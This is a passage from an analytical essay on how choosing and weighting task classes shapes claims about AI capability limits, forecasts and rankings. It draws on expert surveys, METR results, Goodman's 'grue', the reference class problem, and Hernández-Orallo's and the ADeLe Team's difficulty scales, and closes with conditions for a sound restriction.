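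The length and type of work probably explain more. A text model can write a brief without seeing anything, but an animator has to watch the result and notice when a hand passes through a table. Long projects also give a system more chances to spoil the result with a missing file or an inconsistent drawing. METR found much shorter horizons for visual computer use, which fits this explanation, but nobody has tested short visual projects alongside long written ones to separate the effects of length and vision.

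Neither score estimates the share of jobs that AI can do. GDPval covers only the computer work in nursing, but a nurse spends most of a shift with patients. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that need ongoing discussion with a client. To predict unemployment, a forecaster would have to weight tasks by the hours people spend on them, including the hours that both tests omit.

### Dates in expert surveys

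Expert surveys produce different forecasts, and the choice of tasks can't explain all of the differences. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some when unaided machines could do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute used another definition when it surveyed its own panel in April and May 2026, and the table compares all three.

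| Survey | Tasks covered | Required level | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task | Better and cheaper than human workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation | Better and cheaper than human workers | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile | 2050, if before 2100 |

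The forecasts in the first two rows are 69 years apart, which is odd because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too, so full automation of occupations should not come later. Respondents to both questions were told to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, so slow adoption is not a good explanation. The difference therefore comes from the wording. Perhaps "occupation" made people think of everything a surgeon or teacher does in a day, while "task" made them think of test problems.

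Two ways of asking nearly the same question gave median dates 69 years apart, which is a reason to treat both dates with caution. A ten-year gap between two surveys is also poor evidence that one group has a different view of AI, because a difference in wording alone could produce it.

Forecasts also shift as the technology changes. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median year for "every task" was 2060. The next survey asked the same question about the same class of tasks, so the move to 2047 came from new evidence, a change of mood or a different mix of respondents.

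The Forecasting Research Institute's date is close to the first AI Impacts date partly by coincidence. Leaving out physical work should make the date earlier, while requiring the machine to beat the top tenth of professionals should make it later. The 2050 date is also conditional on most panellists agreeing that AGI exists before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, and half of that 80% falls before 2050, so the panel's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%.

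### Which forecasts survive a change of tasks

A claim that AI can do some particular thing is the safest kind, because adding tasks can't refute it. Results on other problems can't change the fact that Astra disproved one of Bloom's chosen conjectures in all six of Epoch's attempts. Similarly, removing tasks can't refute a claim that AI performance is capped on every task.

Some milestones must also come in a fixed order. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* distinguishes an AI that can fully automate AI research from one that can do all digital tasks. AI research is digital work, so the second can't arrive before the first if the success threshold is the same. Forecasters who disagree by decades about both dates must still accept this order, so it is a useful check on their forecasts. The answers to the two AI Impacts questions fail a similar check.

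Rankings are less dependable. Epoch AI's *AI in math* puts Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on a combined index of many tests. Astra has a record 170 in mathematics but trails by 164 to 167 in software engineering, so giving software enough extra weight would reverse the overall order. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) likewise found in *On the Measure of a Model* that people did not always prefer to use the models with higher scores on Chollet's ARC puzzles. A model is sure to keep its lead under every choice of tasks only if it leads on each kind of task that might be given weight.

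A level of performance, such as "98%" or "12 hours", hardly carries over to other tasks. METR's horizons differed by up to 100 times between fields, and Astra scored 97.6% on one type of mathematics problem but 3% on another. Exponential growth has carried over better, because METR found it in several fields, but all of those fields had tests that researchers could score. Naam's figures raise doubts about whether the same growth rate holds for work that is harder to score. Forecasts that depend on a date need both the level and the growth rate, so the choice of tasks affects them most.

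Forecasters do not always need a wide class of tasks, however. Many who expect very fast progress think that AI will soon improve AI, which requires only that machines become good at AI research. Machines could fail at making coffee without undermining that forecast, but the tests used to assess it should cover what AI researchers do.

Recent evidence is mixed. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there had become roughly twice as fast, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the researchers measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Two weeks later, METR published results from a suite of longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*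 (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). One task was to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

These failures matter more to the forecast than the coffee does, because choosing what to test and judging whether an argument is good are part of research. They don't refute the forecast, since AI could greatly speed up research by doing only the programming and the experiments. Suppose these take up 80% of researchers' time and AI makes them instant, while people still do the rest at the old pace. Research would then be five times as fast, and no further gain in programming could make it faster. A forecast of a much larger speed-up therefore depends on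 progress in judgement, and METR has only begun to test the models' judgement.

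## Whether any choice of reasonable tasks can be justified

Someone who wants to forecast automated research can test models on what researchers do. Someone who claims that intelligence in general has a limit has no such guide. Whether people draw the class of tasks by simplicity, physics, evolution or human ability, they have to make a choice that others could dispute. A sceptic can turn this into an argument against every restriction:

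1. A claim that capability has a limit is true only if someone leaves out some tasks or gives them less weight.
2. People who leave tasks out either do so because of how well systems perform on them, which is circular, or rely on a language for describing tasks, a sample of the world, or a purpose.
3. They could have chosen a different language, sample or purpose.
4. So no restriction is neutral, and a claimed limit tells us only about the person who drew up the class.

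Some limits on intelligence hold even if the tasks aren't restricted. For example, every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, and adding tasks can't remove that failure. But such a limit concerns one sequence among infinitely many. The claims people argue about, such as that machines can't do much better than humans, need a restriction. Without one, chess is a counterexample, because machines already play it much better than humans.

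The sceptic's list of possible grounds for restricting the tasks also looks nearly complete. The argument from physics relies on a sample, the data people have chosen to record. The case for Levin's admissible distributions, or for Goldreich's wider class, depends on where problems come from.

### When success decides which tasks count

Legg and Hutter define a more intelligent agent as one that achieves more on average over their environments. Suppose three versions of a program differ only in how long they deliberate. The quickest earns 10 points across all environments. The second earns −10 because it finds a further consideration that misleads it. The slowest earns 20 because it also finds the consideration that corrects the mistake. By this definition, the second version is the least intelligent, although it deliberates longer than the quickest.

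On this definition, nobody could discover that intelligence is a disadvantage. To test whether intelligence helps, we would have to define it differently, perhaps by how well a system plans, remembers and forms abstractions, and then check whether systems that do these things better get better results. The answer would depend on the environments. For example, planning hurts in a world where a powerful being punishes every good planner. Most people would exclude that world because nothing like it is likely to happen, a reason that doesn't depend on whether planning succeeds there.

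Dealings with other agents are a harder case. A seller may prefer to leave goods with a simple escrow program, whose few lines anyone can check, rather than with a brilliant negotiator who might find a way to cheat. The program's visible limits are an advantage here, and such situations are common. If someone defending the claim that intelligence helps excludes these situations as contrived, the claim again becomes true by definition, this time because of the choice of environments.

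A limit hypothesis can become impossible to refute in the same way. Suppose someone defends the claim that no machine will beat trained people by more than 10% at real-world tasks. When a machine beats them by far more at chess, the defender replies that chess is a game. When machines then win at predicting the shapes of proteins, the defender calls that calculation, and when they win at persuading strangers by text, the defender attributes it to typing speed. Each reply may be sensible, but if the defender always finds one, the class of real-world tasks ends up containing only those on which no machine has yet won by more than 10%.

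If a defender of the 10% limit removes every task on which a machine has broken it, the claim is true of every machine tested so far, whatever the results were. The same procedure would work for a limit of 1% or 200%, so the results are not evidence for 10%. A new machine could still break the limit on one of the remaining tasks, but only until the defender removes that task too. Critics of AI make the opposite mistake if they count only tasks that machines have failed, because AI's success rate is then always zero.

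But redrawing a class is sometimes legitimate. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described a similar dispute in mathematics in *Proofs and Refutations*. According to Euler's formula, the corners of a polyhedron minus its edges plus its faces equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One response was to deny that the hollow cube is a polyhedron, which Lakatos called "monster-barring". A better one was to find the step in the proof that fails for hollow solids and limit the theorem to solids for which that step works, because the restriction then explains why the formula holds.

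Someone who defends a limit on intelligence can give a reason why it should hold for the remaining tasks. The reason has to exclude similar tasks whether or not they break the limit, and it should predict results that nobody has yet. For example, coached debaters in the persuasion experiments matched the AI when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did, so a defender could restrict the claim to conversations at human speed. This predicts that machines would have no advantage in spoken conversation, which an experiment could refute. But the defender would have to admit that the original claim underestimated how much speed matters.

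### "Grue" and the choice of language

A defender who ignores the results still has to describe the class in words, and Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) how much can depend on the choice of words. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Yet "all emeralds are green" implies that an emerald first examined in 2031 will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" implies that it will be blue.

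Which words are simple depends on the language, much as the complexity of an environment depends on the reference machine. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition in English mentions a date. People who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" is the same with the colours swapped, would need a date to define "green". They would say a thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is bleen and nobody does.

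The same construction works on a task class such as election forecasting. Say a question is "electic" if it is about an election and is answered before 2030, or if it is about the best move in a chess position and is answered in 2030 or later. Suppose machines and trained people tie on every election question answered before 2030. That record would support "machines can't beat trained people at electic questions" as well as it supports "machines can't beat trained people at election questions". But the claim about electic questions implies that chess programs will stop beating trained people in 2030.

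Nobody would use such a class, but classes described in more ordinary words have a milder version of the same problem. Chess has fixed rules and an opponent, and a program can practise it easily. If the machines' lead at chess extends to other tasks with fixed rules, we should expect them to do well at tax returns. If it extends to tasks with an opponent, we should expect them to do well at negotiation, and if it extends to tasks that are easy to practise, at programming. The same result at chess therefore supports different predictions depending on how we describe the class.

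Goodman's answer was that some words, such as "green" but not "grue", are "entrenched", meaning that people have often used them in predictions that came true. Entrenchment also helps in choosing tasks. METR found that AI does worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it, so the category "tasks that a program can check" has at least some record of being useful for predicting what machines do well, while "real-world tasks" has much less of one.

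The choice of language is therefore not arbitrary, although people could have chosen otherwise. A sceptic may object that trusting words because they worked in the past is itself a prediction from past cases, which is what needed justifying. This objection is fair, but it applies equally to predicting the colour of emeralds, so it gives no special reason to reject claims about limits on intelligence.

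### Which sample of the world?

Every task belongs to many kinds at once, so trying to avoid the problem of language by counting how often each kind occurs leads to the *reference class problem*. Suppose a hospital wants to know how likely a program is to read the next patient's chest X-ray correctly. The program has been right on 95% of all chest X-rays, 90% of children's, 88% of those taken with a portable machine, and nine of the 12 portable X-rays of children. The next patient is a child who needs a portable X-ray, so all four figures apply to her.

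The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Twelve X-rays are too few for reliable statistics, and the rule doesn't determine whether the hospital should use the 90% or the 88%. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that some version of the problem affects every leading account of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. He concluded that the basic probabilities are conditional ones, such as the chance of a correct reading given that the patient is a child.

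Limits depend on the reference class in the same way. Suppose the best possible accuracy is 99% on adults' chest X-rays and 93% on children's. The limit is then 98.4% in a hospital where one patient in ten is a child, and 93% in a children's hospital. There is no single limit for chest X-rays, but each figure can be correct for its hospital, and researchers could discover that either is wrong.

A count of tasks also covers only what someone recorded. Last year's X-rays show nothing about a disease that appears next year.

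### Choosing tasks for a decision

A hospital deciding whether to buy the program has a good reason to prefer one class of tasks. It should test the program on the X-rays it expects to take, and give more weight to those where a mistake would do more harm. Another hospital would choose differently, but this is no objection, because it has a different decision to make.

Choosing tasks to suit a decision answers the hospital's question, but it changes the question for anyone who asked whether intelligence has a limit. Whether that matters depends on why they asked. If they wanted to decide how strictly to regulate AI, they needed the tasks that bear on regulation anyway, but if they were curious about minds in general, they still have no answer. It would be a mistake to choose tasks for a decision and then present the result as a fact about intelligence, for example by using a test of freelance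 work to argue that machines can't reason.

A purpose can also determine what kind of limit is relevant. A hospital that reads thousands of X-rays may care about an AI system's average performance. A company worried about an AI system breaking into its network needs a limit on the system's success that holds for every method of attack, not just on average, because an attacker will use whichever method works best.

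So the sceptic is right that no restriction is neutral, but a claimed limit still reflects more than the choices of the person who defined the class. The ceiling of 98.4% depends on what X-rays show as well as on which patients the hospital counts. Such a limit is relative to a class, as a speed is relative to whatever we measure it against. The claim that no system can do much better than people on "reasonable" tasks is empty only until its defender says which tasks those are.

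### Fixing the class early and varying the weights

If defenders have to publish the class of reasonable tasks before anyone sees the results, they can't narrow it to fit them. But this doesn't make the class a good one, because someone who expects machines to fail at animation can still announce a test that consists mostly of animation.

A sampling rule that ignores how systems are likely to score is better, though it can still produce a lopsided class of tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, taken from the 2024 proceedings of six AI conferences and a few other sources. Few of the questions require any understanding of other people's minds. The rule was not designed to exclude such questions, but AI researchers had published few good tests of that ability.

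Another reply to the sceptic is to require that a limit hold for many plausible weightings. Suppose the best possible score is 0.5 on unpredictable tasks and 1 on all others, and people disagree about whether unpredictable tasks should have 20% of the weight, 40%, or something in between. The highest possible average is 0.9 if they have 20% and 0.8 if they have 40%. Everyone can therefore accept that no system will average more than 0.9, but a limit of 0.8 holds only if unpredictable tasks have the full 40%.

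This is an improvement because it separates the part of a claim that depends on the disputed weights from the part that doesn't. But someone still has to decide which weightings are plausible. If every weighting counts, including those that put all the weight on a single task, then the only limits that hold under all of them are those that hold on every task. Comparisons between systems have the same problem, because Leike and Hutter's result about Pareto optimality means that for any two policies, each does better than the other in some environment.

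### Reporting success at each level of difficulty

An average also doesn't show where a system fails. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) compares two agents that both average 0.8 on five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on each, while the other scores 1 on four tasks and 0 on the fifth. The first looks more general, but if the fifth task is much harder than the rest, we would expect the second agent's scores from any capable system. We need a measure of difficulty to tell these cases apart.

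Hernández-Orallo had already used one in the C-test, an intelligence test in which people continue a series of letters. The series a, d, g, j continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g, because it alternates between two simpler series. The difficulty of a series depends on the length of the shortest program that generates it, with an allowance for how long the program runs. For a letter series, this program is both the task and the solution.

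In most tasks the two differ, because a complex task can be easy, such as a maze of a million irregular rooms in which always going left leads to the exit. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, therefore defines difficulty by the shortest policy that does well enough:

$$h(\mu) = \min_{\pi} \{\, \ell(\pi) : V^{\pi}_{\mu} \ge 1 - \epsilon \,\}$$

Here μ is the task, ℓ(π) is the length of the policy π in bits, V is the policy's expected score (between 0 and 1), and ε is the shortfall the tester tolerates. The maze has low difficulty because "always go left" is a short policy.

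Grading tasks by difficulty avoids one problem with Legg and Hutter's measure, which is that many of the environments it weights most heavily are trivial or hopeless. A task that rewards every action has the lowest difficulty, and one that never rewards any action has infinite difficulty, so a tester can ignore both and concentrate on the range of difficulty where systems differ.

The definition also implies that a system whose program is 80 bits long fails every task with a difficulty above 80, because if it succeeded, the difficulty would be 80 or less. This holds for every class of tasks, so it is another limit that doesn't require restricting the tasks. It avoids the circularity of the shrinking class because it depends on the shortest possible policy, not on which systems someone has tested. But it is nearly useless for large AI models, whose programs run to billions of bits.

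A tester can now plot the share of tasks that a system solves at each difficulty. Hernández-Orallo calls the area under this curve the system's *capability*. His measure of *generality* is highest when the system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. If s(h) is the share of tasks that it solves at difficulty h,

$$\text{capability} = \int_0^\infty s(h)\,dh \qquad \text{generality} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,s(h)\,dh - \text{capability}^2}}$$

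Hernández-Orallo calls the square root the spread. It is zero for a curve that drops directly from 1 to 0 and grows as successes scatter towards harder tasks. The table compares two invented systems with the average human results on the C-test. For the human results, he assumed full success below difficulty 7 and none above 14.

| | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| System P: solves every task up to difficulty 10 | 10 | 0 | Infinite |
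| System Q: solves half of all tasks up to difficulty 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| People on the C-test | 9.86 | 2.57 | 0.39 |

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) defines generality as comprehensive performance "up to a level of difficulty", which a finite system can achieve. This is a good answer to the argument that a finite system can't be general because it can't do everything. The system would have to work out solutions, though, because there are too many to store. By the formula in *I.G*, a list of every possible solution of up to 30 bits takes about 62 billion bits, and a list of those up to 40 bits takes about 86 trillion.

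### Where the choice of tasks comes back

One choice is how to measure difficulty. P and Q have the same capability if we measure difficulty by the length of the solution in bits. But each extra bit doubles the number of possible solutions, and if we measure difficulty by that number instead, P's capability is about 1,000 and Q's is about 524,000. P's generality is infinite on both scales, because P still solves everything up to a certain difficulty.

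The tolerance is another choice, and it affects how difficult a task is. Predicting a fair coin is infinitely difficult if a policy has to score at least 0.7, but as easy as any task if 0.5 is enough, since always guessing heads achieves that.

The tester also has to choose which tasks to include at each difficulty. A system that solves every maze up to difficulty 10 has infinite generality over mazes, even if it can do nothing else. The tester would have to add easy tasks of other kinds to discover this. Hernández-Orallo suggests a universal prior over the tasks at each level, but accepts that this prior still depends on the reference machine. A machine like Hibbard's could put nearly all the weight at a given level on one task. In another version, the tester first picks uniformly at random among solutions of the right length, then picks a task that the chosen solution solves. This gives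 more variety, but the lengths of the solutions still depend on the language used to write them.

Even the difficulty of a single question depends on the class it belongs to. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, gives the example of 30 + 0, which seems easy as a case of addition, but if it were the only question, a system could memorise the answer, and any other sum with an equally short answer would be just as easy. He makes the same point about sorting the letters "gabcdef" and "gdaefcb". The first looks easier because only the g is out of place, but whether it is easier depends on the method of sorting. The reference class problem therefore arises again, because to compare their difficulty we need a large class of similar questions and a distribution of methods that could solve them.

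### Scales for what a question demands

Nobody can compute the shortest adequate policy for most real tasks, so Zhou and colleagues replaced it with written descriptions of difficulty. They drew up 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. The language model GPT-4o rated every question on every scale, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

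For example, a well-known psychological test asks where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has moved it without Sally seeing. This question might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for working with quantities.

A model's ability on a scale is the difficulty level at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the test included many copies of the 699 questions at level 5, that average would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level would be the same.

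However, changing the questions within a level can affect the measured ability. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues used only questions on which no other demand was higher, but another demand could be equally high. A level 4 chemistry question might also require level 4 logic, so a model that is bad at logic would seem to know less chemistry than it does. They report that a smaller selection of the questions gave nearly the same abilities, which is reassuring, though that selection came from the same collection.

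The best evidence for the scales is that they help predict success on new questions. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to predict from a question's ratings whether a given model would answer it correctly. They compared it with a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions and with a program that used numerical summaries of the words. The scores in the table are averages over 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. Each score is the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong, so guessing scores 0.5.

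| Prediction based on | New questions from familiar tasks | Questions from new tasks | Questions from new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Summaries of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

All three lose accuracy as the questions become less familiar, but the ratings lose the least, as we would hope if the scales describe something that tasks have in common. Even so, the score for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The new benchmarks came from the same collection of published tests, so predictions about work in an office or a hospital could be worse. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in their collection and expect more varied questions to reduce it.

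The choice of scales may raise the sceptic's problem again, since Zhou and colleagues adapted many of them from a list of abilities inspired partly by human psychology. The ADeLe Team, the group behind the scales, reply in a later article that the initial choice matters little as long as researchers check which scales predict success. Checking is much better than relying on the list alone, but it can show a scale's value only if the test questions require the ability it measures. The collection has so few questions about other minds that dropping the scale for that ability would hardly affect the predictions, even if the ability is vital in a job such as nursing. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted success about as well as the full set. This may mean that those six abilities matter most everywhere, or only that published benchmarks are rather alike.

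Fixed scales avoid a problem with deriving abilities from the scores of whichever models are available. An ability that every model in a group has explains none of the differences between them, so the analysis misses it. The ADeLe Team point out that studies of this kind have found one, two or three basic abilities in language models, depending on the models and tests. A written scale stays the same when new models appear. It also lets people state a limit without averaging over unrelated tasks, for example that no current model succeeds half the time above a certain level of logical difficulty.

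### Conditions for a restriction

None of these methods singles out one correct class of tasks, but some restrictions are still much better than others. A good one should meet the following conditions:

1. A stranger can tell whether a new task belongs to the class. This requires a list of tasks or a rule for sampling them, along with the scoring rule, the time limit, the permitted tools and the success threshold. "Real-world tasks" fails this condition.
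2. No task is in or out because of how well the tested systems did on it. A reason for leaving out a task that breaks the limit must also exclude similar tasks that fit it.
3. The author states the weights, and whether the limit applies to every task, to the average or to the worst case.
4. The author explains where the tasks come from or which decision depends on them, and does not draw conclusions about anything wider.
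5. The tasks match their label. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with those that their questions measured in practice. By the team's criteria, nine of the benchmarks measured none of the abilities they were meant to.
6. The author reports success at each level of difficulty where possible, and shows how far the result changes under other plausible weights.
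7. The author says in advance what result would refute the claim. Anyone who later redraws the class reports that the original claim failed, and gives the new one a test that it could also fail.
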